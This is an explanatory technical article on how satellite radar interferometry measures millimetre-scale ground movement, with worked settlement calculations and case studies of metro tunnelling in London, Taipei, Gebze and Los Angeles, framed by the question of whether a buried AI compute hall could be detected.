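# Satellite radar interferometry of ground movement above tunnels, mines and underground halls

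## How satellite radar measures movement of the ground

Satellite radar interferometry, or InSAR, measures how far the surface of the ground has moved between two dates by comparing radar images of the same place taken from orbit. Where the surface reflects radar steadily, as roofs and bare rock do, the method can detect movements of a few millimetres. Geologists use it to study earthquakes and volcanoes. Engineers use it over cities, mines and tunnels, because digging, draining or heating the ground usually shifts the surface above, if only slightly.

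Space agencies have stored suitable radar images since the early 1990s, and many of them are free. Anyone can use them to measure ground movement that nobody was looking for when it happened. Whether a state or company could dig and run a buried compute hall (an underground hall filled with AI servers and their power and cooling equipment) without leaving a trace in these images depends on what a radar satellite measures, how precisely, how often it passed overhead, and how much the ground moved.

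### Radar images and phase

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses down and to one side and records the echoes. Each patch of ground returns many echoes as the satellite flies past, and a computer combines them as if a single antenna several kilometres long had received them. This gives a far sharper image than the real antenna could produce. According to *InSAR Principles* (2007), a European Space Agency training manual, SAR works through cloud because it uses microwaves and at night because it supplies its own signal. Most ground-movement work uses one imaging mode of Sentinel-1, a European series of SAR satellites. *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the satellites' height as 698 km and the mode's coverage as a strip 250 km wide, at a resolution of 5 by 20 m.

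Each pixel of a SAR image records the amplitude and phase of the radar echo. The amplitude is the echo's strength, which depends on the roughness and electrical properties of the surface. Analysts can compare amplitudes to find new roads or heaps of spoil, but not to measure movement. The phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. Since the pulse travels out and back, a distance r gives a phase of 4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. A full cycle is 2π, so the phase repeats each time the distance grows by half a wavelength, typically a few centimetres, and does not show how many whole cycles have passed.

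The phase of a single image is useless on its own because it is effectively random. Each pixel contains many small reflecting objects at slightly different distances, and its phase comes from the sum of their reflections. In an ESA course on SAR, López-Dekker (2010) notes that the phase can run through about 100 cycles within one pixel of the German satellite TerraSAR-X. If the same objects are in the same arrangement when the satellite returns, the random part is the same on both dates, and subtracting one phase from the other removes it and leaves the change in distance. Coherence, a score from 0 to 1, measures how well the random parts cancel. It falls when leaves grow or a bulldozer rearranges the ground, and specialists call this loss decorrelation.

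### From two images to a map of movement

The Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 InSAR Product Guide* describes the procedure that NASA's radar archive runs for users on request. Software first aligns the later image with the earlier one, repeating the process until they match to within 0.02 of a pixel. A further correction improves the match to better than 0.01 of a pixel. Sentinel-1 records each strip in short overlapping bursts, and the correction uses the overlaps, where even a tiny misalignment causes a phase jump between one burst and the next.

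The program then multiplies each pixel of one image by the complex conjugate of the matching pixel in the other, which leaves the difference between their phases. The map of these differences is the interferogram. Ground movement causes only part of the differences at this stage. The satellite never returns to exactly the same point, and hills seen from two slightly different positions produce a stereo effect that also changes the phase. The program therefore uses the known orbits and a digital model of the terrain to calculate the pattern that motionless ground would have produced, and subtracts it.

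An error of height h in the terrain model produces a false movement of roughly Bh/(r sin θ), where B is the sideways distance between the two viewpoints, r is the distance to the ground and θ is the angle of the beam from the vertical. For a sample pair in the Alaska guide, B is 58 m and r is 880 km, so with θ at 35 degrees, a height error of 10 m gives a false movement of about 1 mm. This error is tolerably small because operators keep Sentinel-1 in a narrow orbital tube, which keeps B small. According to the guide, interferograms fail altogether at a separation of about 5 km.

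The Alaska service then averages neighbouring pixels to reduce noise, which leaves a resolution of 160 m by default, or 80 m on request. This is ample for an earthquake, but a dip in the ground only a few tens of metres wide can disappear within one averaged pixel, so anyone looking for tunnels has to process the images at a finer resolution.

The phase differences still run only from −π to π. Unwrapping adds the missing whole cycles so that the phase changes smoothly from pixel to pixel. The program leaves out pixels with coherence below 0.1 and works outward from a reference point, whose value it sets to zero. By default, this point is a pixel with the highest coherence in the scene, but it may itself be moving. Every value on the finished map is a movement relative to that point. If the reference point sinks by 3 mm, stable ground elsewhere appears to rise by 3 mm.

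The last step turns phase into distance:

d = λΔφ/4π

Here Δφ is the unwrapped phase difference and d is the change in distance between the satellite and the ground. In the Alaska service's convention, a positive phase means movement away from the satellite, but its displacement files reverse the sign, so positive values mean movement towards the satellite. Readers who compare maps from different producers need to check the sign convention, since a mistake makes sinking look like uplift.

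### Fringes, and movements too large to count

For Sentinel-1, with its wavelength of 5.6 cm, one full cycle of phase corresponds to half of that, 2.8 cm. On a colour-coded interferogram each cycle appears as a band running once through the colours, called a fringe, so counting fringes from the edge of a subsidence bowl to its centre gives the movement in steps of 2.8 cm. Radar engineers label the wavelengths with letters:

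| Band | Wavelength | Movement per fringe | Ambiguous above |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | about 3 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.75 cm |
| C | 5.6 cm | 2.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| L | about 24 cm | 12 cm | 6 cm |

The last column follows from an assumption made in unwrapping, that two neighbouring pixels differ by less than half a cycle, or a quarter of a wavelength in distance. Suppose one pixel in a C-band pair moves 2.0 cm further away from the satellite than the pixel next to it. The true difference is about +0.7 cycles, but this gives the same phase reading as −0.3 cycles. The software chooses −0.3 because it is smaller in size, so the map shows 0.8 cm of movement towards the satellite. The same limit applies between successive dates when an analyst follows a single point over time.

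Slow movement stays well below the limit of 1.4 cm per interval between neighbouring points. With one image every 12 days, that limit is about 43 cm a year, far more than most buildings would survive. A collapse or an explosion can exceed it because all the movement falls within one interval. TU Wien's *Phase Unwrapping* describes the Ridgecrest earthquake in California, where the displacement was so large that the phase wrapped several times. Unwrapping can then give poor results. Raising the coherence threshold makes the solution more stable but leaves holes in the map, often where the ground moved most.

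### Vertical, east-west and north-south movement

A single interferogram measures movement only along the line of sight, the slanted direction from satellite to ground. For Sentinel-1, that line leans 20 to 45 degrees from the vertical. Data producers often divide the measured movement by the cosine of this angle and label the result "vertical", which is correct only if the ground moved straight up or down. Above an excavation, the ground at the sides usually also moves inward.

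A second viewing direction helps. SAR satellites circle the Earth nearly over the poles. On the ascending half of the orbit they travel north and on the descending half south. Sentinel-1 always points its beam to the right of its track, so on an ascending pass it views a site from the west and on a descending pass from the east. Write U for upward and E for eastward movement, count movement towards the satellite as positive, and neglect the north-south part for the moment:

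ascending = U cos θ − E sin θ

descending = U cos θ + E sin θ

Adding the two equations gives U, and subtracting them gives E. Suppose the ascending series shows −6 mm and the descending series −10 mm at θ = 35 degrees. Then U is −16/(2 × 0.82), or about −10 mm, which is sinking, and E is −4/(2 × 0.57), or about −3.5 mm, which is movement to the west. In practice the two angles differ slightly and the passes fall on different days, so analysts solve the equations with the actual angles and interpolate between dates.

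The radar barely detects north-south movement. The track in the Alaska guide's sample file runs about 13 degrees off true north-south, so at the same beam angle 10 mm of upward movement adds 8.2 mm to the line-of-sight reading and 10 mm of eastward movement changes it by 5.6 mm, but 10 mm of northward movement changes it by only 1.3 mm. This small change has the same sign on both passes, so it does not cancel when the two readings are added, and 10 mm of northward movement appears in the result as about 1.6 mm of false sinking. A trough above an east-west tunnel, where the ground slides inward from north and south, is therefore harder to reconstruct in full than one above a north-south tunnel.

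### Sources of error

CEOS, the committee through which space agencies coordinate their Earth observation, divides the phase of an interferogram into terrain, surface displacement, and noise, which includes the effects of the atmosphere and the ionosphere. The lower atmosphere usually causes the most error. Water vapour slows the radar pulse, so the ground appears farther away on a humid day, often by a centimetre or more. The resulting pattern can look just like subsidence, and over mountains it follows the relief, because a valley lies under more air than a summit. The ionosphere, the electrically charged layer above, disturbs long wavelengths more than short ones, so it mainly affects L-band radar.

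Vegetation reduces coherence. C-band pulses scatter from leaves and twigs, which never return to the same arrangement, and the Alaska guide describes X-band coherence as even more fragile. L-band penetrates the canopy and returns some signal from the forest floor. X-band is therefore the most sensitive to small movements but loses coherence soonest, while L-band keeps coherence over longer intervals but shows a much smaller phase change for the same movement. Dry snow delays the pulse, and wet snow destroys coherence. Rain changes soil moisture, which alters the depth from which the echo comes back and shifts the phase by the equivalent of a few millimetres of movement, even when the ground has not moved.

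Steep slopes can prevent the radar from measuring parts of the ground. On a slope facing the radar, the top can be as near to the satellite as the foot, so their echoes land in the same pixel (layover). Ground behind a ridge may return no echo at all. The satellite's pass in the opposite direction often covers the slope that the first one missed, but with only one line of sight there, vertical movement cannot be separated from east-west movement.

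People can also interfere with the signal, by accident or on purpose. Miranda and colleagues report that Sentinel-1's processing has cut contamination by stray radio signals from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent since 2022. They add that jamming persists over certain areas and has increased in sensitive regions. Images of the ground near a military site may therefore be degraded.

### Many images instead of two

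Most of these errors change from one date to the next, while subsidence continues. An InSAR time series uses this difference to tell them apart, following each point through dozens or hundreds of images. Two families of methods are most common, and many programs now combine them.

Persistent-scatterer methods use points whose echo stays stable for years, such as building corners, pylons and boulders. One strong reflector dominates each of these pixels, so weaker echoes from around it hardly affect the signal. To find candidates, the program divides the variation in each pixel's amplitude across all the images by its average amplitude. A low ratio suggests that the phase is steady too. Such points are dense in cities, sparse in farmland and almost absent in forest. They suit narrow subsidence troughs well because each is a single pixel at full resolution.

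Small-baseline methods instead measure ground with no dominant reflector, such as dry soil or scrub. They average neighbouring pixels and pair only images taken close together in time and from nearly the same viewpoint, before coherence has decayed. *DefoEye*, a program for Sentinel-1 data (Taheri Dehkordi, Hashemi and Naghibi, 2026), pairs images no more than 48 days and 250 m apart, so that each image connects to eight others. The overlapping pairs provide a check. The movement from date 1 to date 2 plus the movement from date 2 to date 3 should equal the movement measured directly from date 1 to date 3, and a missed cycle leaves a remainder. The program discards an interferogram if the remainder exceeds 1.5 radians in every such loop that includes it. A least-squares fit then finds the movement at each date that best agrees with the remaining pairs, giving more weight to coherent ones.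 The program estimates the atmospheric effect on a given day by averaging the interferograms that share that day, since the same air affects them all.

DefoEye also applies a smoothness constraint, which suppresses implausibly large jumps between dates but can blunt a real one. A network of image pairs taken a short time apart can also add up small biases from soil moisture into a false trend. In *Near-Real-Time InSAR Phase Estimation for Large-Scale Surface Displacement Monitoring*, Staniewicz, Mirzaee and colleagues (2025) reduce that bias with phase linking, which estimates one consistent phase history from all possible pairs, including those far apart in time. In their simulation of 60 images taken 12 days apart, with coherence fading on a scale of 60 days, ordinary averaged interferograms became markedly worse after about 30 days, while phase linking stayed close to the theoretical limit.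 On real data, the method recovered subtle uplift at the Three Sisters volcano in Oregon, where forest and seasonal snow make C-band measurement hard. However, a volcano swells over a far wider area than a tunnel disturbs.

### How precise a rate can be

Suppose each image gives a point's position along the line of sight with a random error σ, independent from date to date, and an analyst fits a straight line through N evenly spaced images over T years. The error of the slope is about

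√12 · σ / (T√N)

With σ = 5 mm, T = 3 years and N = 90, roughly one image every 12 days, the error in the rate of movement is √12 × 5/(3 × √90) ≈ 0.6 mm a year. For purely vertical movement viewed at 35 degrees from the vertical, it is about 0.75 mm a year. Doubling the number of images within the same three years divides the error by 1.4, but continuing for six years at the same pace divides it by 2.8, from 0.6 to about 0.2 mm a year. If the ground moved in a single step halfway through the three years, the analyst compares the average position before and after, and the error of that difference is about 1 mm.

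These are best cases, because real errors are not independent. Damp soil stays damp for weeks, humid summers come back every year, and steel roofs expand with the season. Ten readings from one wet month therefore contain much less information than ten independent readings. If each error carries over half of the one before, the error of the rate grows by a factor of √3, from 0.6 to about 1 mm a year. Errors that drift for years are worse, because they look like slow subsidence and more images do not average them away. Any instability of the reference point also enters every measurement in full.

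Comparisons with other instruments roughly support this. Staniewicz and colleagues report agreement with GPS stations to within millimetres a year. Taheri Dehkordi and colleagues compared their displacements with ten satellite-positioning stations in Bologna, Gotland and Houston and found typical differences of 4.3 to 11.9 mm, so the assumed 5 mm is near the low end of the range. With 11.9 mm, the formula gives about 1.5 mm a year. At Karaj in Iran, where no station was available, they compared their rates with those from other processing software. The patterns matched closely (a correlation of 0.98), but the rates typically differed by 4.8 mm a year. The choice of program and settings can evidently matter more than random noise, so claims of sub-millimetre precision at sites without ground instruments deserve some suspicion.

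### The archives

The usable record begins with ERS-1, which ESA launched in 1991.

| Satellites | Band | Period | Usual repeat | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS-1 and ERS-2 (ESA) | C | 1991–2011 | 35 days | free |
| Envisat (ESA) | C | 2002–2012 | 35 days | free |
| ALOS (Japan) | L | 2006–2011 | 46 days | free |
| ALOS-2 and ALOS-4 (Japan) | L | from 2014 and 2024 | 14 days | mostly by purchase or research agreement |
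| TerraSAR-X (Germany) | X | from 2007 | 11 days | purchase or research agreement |
| COSMO-SkyMed (Italy) | X | from 2007 | 16 days for one satellite, less with several | purchase or research agreement |
| Sentinel-1 (EU and ESA) | C | from 2014 | 12 days, 6 with two satellites | free |
| NISAR (US and India) | L, and S in some regions | from 2025 | 12 days | free |

The archives can have fewer images than the repeat times allow. TerraSAR-X and COSMO-SkyMed image mostly what customers order, so their archives are dense over some cities and volcanoes but can be empty over a remote hillside. The ERS and Envisat archives also have gaps, and ERS-2 lost much of its value for interferometry after its gyroscopes failed in 2001. Miranda and colleagues say that all high- and medium-resolution ERS and Envisat images are now online, free to registered users, and that ESA is still recovering data to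 fill gaps.

Systematic coverage starts with Sentinel-1. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission*, Sentinel-1A launched in April 2014 and Sentinel-1B in April 2016. Together they could pass over the same ground every six days, but only Europe and some areas of rapid uplift or subsidence received images that often. Most land received one every 12 days. Sentinel-1B lost power in December 2021, and some areas had little or no coverage until April 2025, by which time its replacement, Sentinel-1C, was acquiring images regularly. One part of the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta in Alaska, for example, had no image in the summer of 2022 before 15 August. Those forty months are the weakest stretch of the Sentinel-1 record, but whether they matter depends on the site, because the remaining satellite still covered much of the world every 12 days.

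The Sentinel-1 constellation is complete again, which restores the six-day repeat. Calibrated data from Sentinel-1D are available from 17 April 2026. Sentinel-1C provided no data while it moved to a new orbital position between 9 and 24 June, and Sentinel-1A stopped collecting on 29 June after 12 years. ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026) describes 1C and 1D as performing very well on opposite sides of the globe. On 1 November 2026 the operators reported a disruption that affected both satellites and five other European ones. Spider's Web's *Tajemnicza usterka nad naszymi głowami. Aż 7 kluczowych satelitów z problemami* (2026) notes that the notice gave no cause and did not establish a failure in orbit, so the fault could lie in ground stations or data processing.

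NISAR, a joint mission of NASA and the Indian space agency ISRO, launched on 30 July 2025 and adds the first free global L-band coverage on a 12-day cycle. The Seismological Society of America's *NISAR Urgent Response Products for Earthquakes* (2026) describes a 24 cm L-band radar that runs over all the land within reach and a 12 cm S-band radar that runs over South Asia and a few other places. NASA's *US-India Satellite Delivers Data, Reveals ‘Hummingbird’ in Antarctica* (2026) reports coverage of nearly all land and ice twice every 12 days, up to 77.5 degrees north. NISAR points its beam to the left of its track, the opposite side to Sentinel-1, so combining data from the two missions may recover a little of the missing north-south movement.

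The NISAR archive is not yet uniform. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Available NISAR Data*, fully validated L-band products appeared on 6 November 2026 and cover images taken since 21 October. Partly validated products go back to 17 June, and for earlier months the public has only uncalibrated samples and a few longer series chosen for testing. In July, NASA expected to release all the earlier data by the end of the year, but the November schedule moves their reprocessing to 2027. Until then, anyone who combines the versions risks mistaking a change in software for movement of the ground. The record is also too short to measure slow movement precisely. With the same 5 mm error per image, one year of NISAR passes gives a rate only to within about 3 mm a year. For slow movements before 2025, the free data over most of the world are C-band, which gives poor results under dense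 forest.

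## Metro tunnels in soft ground: London and Taipei

A tunnel bored through clay or sand typically lowers the street above it by about a centimetre, several times the random error of a good InSAR time series. Contractors usually survey the same streets with instruments on the ground, so metro projects offer a good check on what the radar detects and misses. Crossrail, the railway under central London now called the Elizabeth line, is one of the best documented of these projects.

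### Why the ground sinks

Contractors usually dig metro tunnels in soft ground with a tunnel boring machine, a steel cylinder (the shield) with a rotating cutting head at its front. Inside the tail of the shield, the crew bolts concrete segments into a ring, and jacks push against the finished ring to drive the machine forward. Because the ring has to fit inside the shield, it is narrower than the hole, and the shield leaves a gap several centimetres wide around the ring as it moves forward. The crew pumps grout into this gap, but the soil may start to close in before the grout hardens, and the grout shrinks a little as it sets.

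The machine also takes in extra soil at the front. The weight of the ground pushes soil and water towards the opening, and the crew holds them back by keeping the chamber behind the cutting head under pressure. If the pressure is too low, soil creeps inwards and the machine removes more than the tunnel's own volume of ground. The cutting head is slightly wider than the shield so that the machine can steer without jamming, and soil also moves into the gap this leaves around the shield.

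The ground above a tunnel settles to replace the soil lost around it. The movement spreads sideways towards the surface, where it forms a wide, very shallow dip called the settlement trough. Volume loss is the volume of this trough as a percentage of the volume excavated. Wet clay keeps its volume in the short term, so the trough's volume is about the same as that of the lost soil. Loose sand can compact as it moves, which enlarges the trough, and dense sand can expand, which shrinks it. Clay may keep settling for months or years as the water pressure disturbed by digging evens out, a process called consolidation.

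### The shape of the trough

Engineers describe the cross-section of the trough with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that the American engineer Ralph Peck proposed in 1969:

S(x) = Smax · exp(−x²/2i²)

S(x) is the settlement at a horizontal distance x from the tunnel's centreline, and Smax is the settlement directly above it. The trough width i is the distance from the centreline to the steepest part of the curve. Macchiarulo, Milillo and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated InSAR monitoring and structural assessment of tunnelling-induced building deformations*, calculate it from the depth z of the tunnel:

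i = Kz

K depends on the soil and is about 0.5 in clay and less in sand. The area under the curve, √(2π)·i·Smax, is the volume of the trough per metre of tunnel. It must equal the volume loss VL times the cross-section of a tunnel of diameter D, which gives

Smax = VL · (πD²/4) / (√(2π) · i)

Crossrail's machines cut tunnels about 7.1 m in diameter. A tunnel of that diameter has a cross-section of 39.6 m², so a volume loss of 1 per cent is 0.396 m³ per metre of tunnel. If the tunnel is 25 m deep in clay and K = 0.5, i is 12.5 m and Smax is 0.396/(2.51 × 12.5), or about 13 mm.

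The ground also slides inwards. Macchiarulo and colleagues use a standard approximation in which the horizontal movement is the settlement multiplied by x/z. For the same tunnel:

| Distance from centreline | Settlement | Inward movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 12.6 mm | 0 mm |
| 12.5 m | 7.7 mm | 3.8 mm |
| 25 m | 1.7 mm | 1.7 mm |
| 37.5 m | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm |

Nearly all the movement therefore lies in a strip about 75 m wide. A default Alaska product, with 160 m resolution, would average this strip with at least as much stable ground. A tunnel twice as deep would produce a trough twice as wide and half as deep, because the trough's volume would stay the same.

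Most metro lines have two parallel tunnels, and engineers add the two settlement curves together. At Crossrail's average volume loss of 0.7 per cent, each tunnel in the example would produce a trough 9 mm deep. If the tunnels' centrelines were 20 m apart, the troughs would merge into one about 13 mm deep and 95 m wide.

The curve describes settlement in open ground. A stiff building resists bending, so it can spread the settlement over a greater width and, near the tunnel, press the soil down further. The curve also leaves out how settlement varies along the tunnel while the machine is passing, when the ground ahead has not yet moved and the ground behind has nearly finished moving. Macchiarulo and colleagues consider it a good description of the settlement that remains once the machine has gone, which is also what an analyst would find in an archive.

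### The trough above Crossrail

Giardina, Milillo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of InSAR monitoring data for post-tunnelling settlement damage assessment*, looked for the Crossrail trough in 72 images from COSMO-SkyMed, the Italian X-band satellites. The images have a resolution of 3 m and run from April 2011, a year before construction began, to December 2015. They did not have to be ordered for the tunnel, because the Italian Space Agency had a standing programme to image cities of more than 100,000 people every 16 days, though the London series averages only one image every 24 days. The team used persistent scatterers, which are far more numerous in X-band images of cities than in images from the older C-band satellites.

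They first measured the error on ground that should not have moved, using street-level points on a part of Oxford Street about 150 m from the nearest tunnel, far outside the trough. The processing gives each point a coherence score, which measures how well its phase in all the images fits the estimated movement. Points scoring above 0.9 appeared to move by 3.3 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 mm. The average is probably due in part to the reference point, which would not change the shape of a trough. The 2.5 mm scatter limits the detection of a trough and is about a fifth of the settlement in the worked example.

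The paper then compares two neighbouring lines across the tunnels, one with satellite points and the other with precise levelling, in which surveyors measure the height of fixed studs with an optical level. The two profiles had the same general shape and depth, and both lay close to the sum of two Gaussian curves with a volume loss of 0.7 per cent and K = 0.5. These values were averages for the Crossrail route, so the curve had not been fitted to this street. The match is persuasive, although the paper calls it only reasonable, and the two lines were not in quite the same place.

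Giardina and colleagues converted the line-of-sight readings to settlement by assuming that the ground moved straight down. This causes little error in central London because Crossrail runs roughly east-west. The ground slides inwards from north and south, and the radar would register the 3.8 mm of inward movement in the table as only about half a millimetre. Above a north-south tunnel, the same assumption would distort the trough more, making one side look too deep and the other too shallow.

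A nine-storey concrete building beside the tunnels had many scatterers on it. Its settlement profile was wider and less curved than the street's, and it sank more than the street directly above the tunnels, as laboratory models had predicted for a stiff building with one end over a tunnel. In a city, radar signals return mostly from roofs and façades, so the shape of a trough measured by satellite depends partly on how buildings bend. Macchiarulo and colleagues later extended the analysis of the COSMO-SkyMed images to 858 buildings along 8 km of the route, more than any contractor would fit with instruments.

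Such detail is possible because so many points are measured. Garcia Robles, Black and Salvá Gomar (2016), in *Correlation study between in-situ auscultation and satellite interferometry*, processed 38 COSMO-SkyMed images from April 2011 to August 2013 and obtained an average of 24,800 points per square kilometre, or one for every 40 m². At that density, a 100 m length of a trough 75 m wide contains nearly 190 points. The trough shows up as many neighbouring points that have sunk together, so no single point has to be very accurate.

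### Running tunnels, stations and shafts

The map by Garcia Robles and colleagues shows a path of subsidence along the route, with further movement around stations and shafts. Settlement above the running tunnels (the stretches between stations) differs from settlement above the stations in timing as much as in depth. A boring machine passes under a street once, and the ground drops within days. Near Bond Street station, a narrow strip of settlement appeared along Conduit Street between February and May 2013. At nearby North Audley Street, the ground sank by 5 to 6 mm in March 2013. Above a running tunnel, the time series is typically flat, steps down, then flattens again.

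At a station, crews sink shafts, pump out groundwater, build walls and enlarge tunnels over several years, and each operation moves the ground. West of Bond Street station, the radar recorded strong subsidence in May and June 2012, then a rise until January 2013, then steady sinking until August. At Limmo shaft and the Victoria Dock portal in east London, which were among the places that moved most, the surface sank from January to September 2012, rose until December, and began to sink again in April 2013. Garcia Robles and colleagues link movement of this kind to the removal and return of groundwater, which can affect a much wider area than the tunnel itself.

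Grouting can also raise the ground. Where settlement threatened buildings, Crossrail injected grout beneath them to lift the soil, a technique called compensation grouting. A shallow final trough therefore does not prove that little soil was lost, because grouting may have replaced some of the lost volume.

Near Whitechapel station, two sides of a single building each sank by 10 mm, but at different stages of the work. The western part sank fairly steadily from September 2012, while the part on Brady Street dropped within June 2013. An analyst who compared only the first and last images would miss this difference in timing.

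Garcia Robles and colleagues compared their radar series with measurements from levelling and from total stations, which are automatic theodolites that track reflecting prisms. Crossrail had specified an accuracy of 1 mm for both. Where the periods overlapped, the ground measurements also showed most of the sudden movements in the radar series, including a brief rise at Soho Square shortly before April 2013. Some pairs of series differed by a constant amount because they had different zero points.

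Free satellite images can also show movement at stations. At Gebze, near Istanbul, an 11-station metro line has been under construction since 2018. *Evaluating Metro Construction Impacts on Urban Ground Stability Using Multi-Temporal Sentinel-1 InSAR* (Coskun, Bayik and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 images from 2019 to 2025 and finds most of the movement at Darıca, the first station. One point there was stable until late 2020, then moved about 40 mm in a year and another 20 mm over the next four. The other stations examined moved less. There was no ground survey to compare with, and the images came from only one viewing direction, so vertical movement could not be separated from horizontal. Construction is still a plausible cause, since a natural process would be unlikely to start so abruptly at several stations at once.

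### Crossrail's own verdict

In *The use of InSAR (Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar) to complement control* (2017), González Martí, Nevard and Sanchez, who worked with Crossrail's radar data, describe the project's experience with TerraSAR-X, the German X-band system, which supplied an image every 11 days from August 2013. They recommend using InSAR in cities before and after construction, but advise against using it as the only source of information during construction.

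One reason is the eleven-day interval between images, which is far too long for site engineers, who need to know within hours if a building starts to sink. Crossrail's project teams received readings every shift. Most of the settlement at a given point also happens quickly, while the machine travels about five times i (roughly 60 m in the worked example) as it approaches and leaves. *Mapping Tunneling-Induced Uneven Ground Subsidence Using Sentinel-1 SAR Interferometry* (Liu, Zhou and Gutierrez, 2022) reports that the machine that bored twin metro tunnels beneath downtown Los Angeles averaged over 122 m a week. At that speed, 60 m takes three or four days, so nearly all the settlement can fall between two images.

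A sudden drop can also be too large to measure unambiguously at the radar's wavelength. The direction of movement becomes ambiguous when the ground moves half a phase cycle between images, which is a quarter of the 31 mm wavelength, or about 7.8 mm along the line of sight. For a satellite looking down at 30 degrees from the vertical, this corresponds to 9 mm of settlement. González Martí and colleagues put the limit at 15 mm, half the wavelength, but that is a full cycle. In practice, they report that errors may occur when the ground moves more than 10 mm between measurements, which is closer to the 9 mm limit.

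Between Whitechapel and Liverpool Street, boring machines passed in December 2014 and again in February 2015, and each passage lowered the ground by around 10 mm. In one area the radar series showed two downward steps. In another area 90 m away, in the same position above the tunnels, the second passage appeared as a rise that almost cancelled the first step. This can happen because 10 mm of settlement, viewed at 30 degrees from the vertical, is 8.7 mm along the line of sight, slightly more than half of the 15.5 mm cycle. The software selects the smaller possible movement, 15.5 − 8.7 = 6.8 mm towards the satellite, and converts it to a rise of about 8 mm. The true movement is so close to half a cycle that a millimetre of noise is enough to change whether the software reports a rise or a fall.

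At Farringdon station, crews widened a tunnel in August 2014 by digging in short steps and spraying concrete on the exposed ground. The surface sank by 10 to 20 mm, and the radar series again contained errors. Crossrail repaired errors of this kind by hand, adding a constant to the values after the jump so that they matched levelling or more reliable radar points nearby. The route was so long that nobody reviewed the whole dataset in detail, and González Martí and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes remain.

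This error matters less to someone searching an archive years later than to a site engineer, because a false rise along a narrow strip is nearly as conspicuous as real sinking. But if the software reverses the movement from only one of the two machines' passages, the false rise offsets the real sinking and the final map may look almost blank. The disturbance is then visible only in the time series, in the two months between the passages. Sentinel-1 is less prone to this error because its longer wavelength raises the limit to about 17 mm of settlement at a beam angle of 35 degrees.

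Garcia Robles and colleagues identify another way software can miss ground movement above a tunnel. Standard persistent-scatterer programs start by assuming that each point moves at a constant rate, and use this assumption to separate ground movement from atmospheric effects, but tunnelling moves the ground suddenly, in a step. The program may attribute part of the step to the atmosphere and remove it, or give the point a low score because its movement does not fit a straight line. An analyst who keeps only the best-fitting points would then discard some of those above the tunnel. The researchers therefore compared this score with the ordinary coherence between pairs of images. Where the radar echo was steady but the straight line fitted badly, they suspected sudden movement. They left those points out of the atmospheric estimate and recalculated the points' movement without assuming a constant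 rate.

### Before and after construction

InSAR worked better once the large movements were over. Crossrail had to show that settlement had slowed to less than 2 mm a year. Satellite data for the whole central section cost tens of thousands of pounds, compared with hundreds of thousands for prisms and manual surveys. Old images also let the engineers study ground that nobody had surveyed before the work began.

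Such a baseline can prevent a tunnel project from being blamed for movement it did not cause. At Whitechapel, instruments on the London Underground track recorded steady sinking of about 8 mm a year from March 2012, before any Crossrail work there that could have caused it. Loose track ballast or the local geology may have been responsible. Radar confirmed the movement, with two nearby persistent scatterers sinking at about 9 mm a year from August 2013. However, two points are few, and either could be lost if the surface were altered.

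Between July and October 2015, the TerraSAR-X series showed the ground rising across central London, from Paddington to Canary Wharf, and then sinking until December. Levelling did not show this. González Martí and colleagues argue that the surveyors' benchmarks had risen with the ground around them, and that the radar gave the absolute movement. But InSAR also measures movement relative to a reference point. If that point had sunk slightly, or if a seasonal atmospheric effect had survived the processing, the map could have looked much the same. The case for ruling out Crossrail as the cause is stronger, because the rise also appeared well outside the area that the tunnels could affect.

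### Free images above a narrow trough in Taipei

Crossrail's analysts used X-band images with 3 m resolution, which exist for relatively few places. Sentinel-1 images are free and cover far more of the world, but their pixels are about 20 m long in the satellite's direction of travel, which is roughly north-south. Only three or four pixels fit across a 70 m wide trough that follows an east-west street.

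Rivas, Haghshenas Haghighi and Motagh (2026), in *Modeling tunnel excavation in Taipei, Taiwan, using a Gaussian trough*, tested whether this is enough. They studied an eastward extension of Taipei's Red Line, where very soft sediments give way to hard rock over short distances. They kept the images at full resolution and combined ascending and descending passes to measure vertical and east-west movement between January 2021 and August 2025. Local troughs appeared along Fude Street and Xinyi Road, and the fastest points sank 42 mm a year.

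Gaussian curves fitted the profiles well, with an R² (the share of the variation in settlement that the curve accounts for) between 0.92 and 0.96. The estimated widths were about 100 m at Fude Street and 70 m at Xinyi Road. Full-resolution Sentinel-1 data can therefore reproduce the shape of a trough about as wide as the one in the worked example. But a high R² is little evidence that the depth is right, because the fit would be just as good if every reading were 20 per cent too large.

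The movement is also surprisingly large for bored tunnels. If 42 mm a year had continued throughout the study, the total would be about 19 cm. If the 70 m at Xinyi Road is the full width of the trough, or about 6i, then 19 cm at its centre implies that the ground lost more than 5 m³ per metre of line. Digging two ordinary metro tunnels removes about 60 to 80 m³ per metre, so the volume loss would have to be at least 7 per cent, many times the Crossrail average. This is only a rough estimate, since the peak rate may have applied at one spot or for a short time. Digging from the surface or slow consolidation of the soft sediments may well account for much of the sinking. Rivas and colleagues found additional subsidence near the construction site at the end of the line.

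The horizontal results are harder to explain. Most points moved west, but those directly above the excavation moved east. The standard model predicts that the ground slides towards the centreline from both sides. On a line running east, that movement would be mostly north-south, which the radar can barely detect. Rivas and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the excavation.

The Taipei results show that free satellite images can resolve a narrow trough when the settlement is large, but not whether they can detect the settlement of about a centimetre that a well-run boring machine causes.

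### Los Angeles: a smaller movement and a shallow hall

Liu and colleagues provide a closer test, again with Sentinel-1. The two Los Angeles tunnels are 6.7 m in diameter and lie beneath 8 to 40 m of ground. The team used 32 ascending and 35 descending images from January 2017 to February 2018, when the machine bored both tunnels. The ground along the route sank unevenly, by up to about 12 mm a year. The team found no concentrated settlement there in 27 images from 2016, before the machine arrived, so the tunnels are the likely cause.

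Tunnelling makes the ground drop in a step rather than sink steadily, so the yearly rate has to be converted into a drop. If the ground drops suddenly halfway through a series, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is 1.5 times the drop divided by the length of the series. Over these 13 months, 12 mm a year corresponds to a sudden drop of about 9 mm, which is ordinary for such a tunnel. If each image has a random error of 5 mm, combining the two directions would give the vertical rate to within about 2.3 mm a year, so the largest rates are well above the noise. Rates of 3 or 4 mm a year are clearly distinguishable from noise only where many neighbouring points agree.

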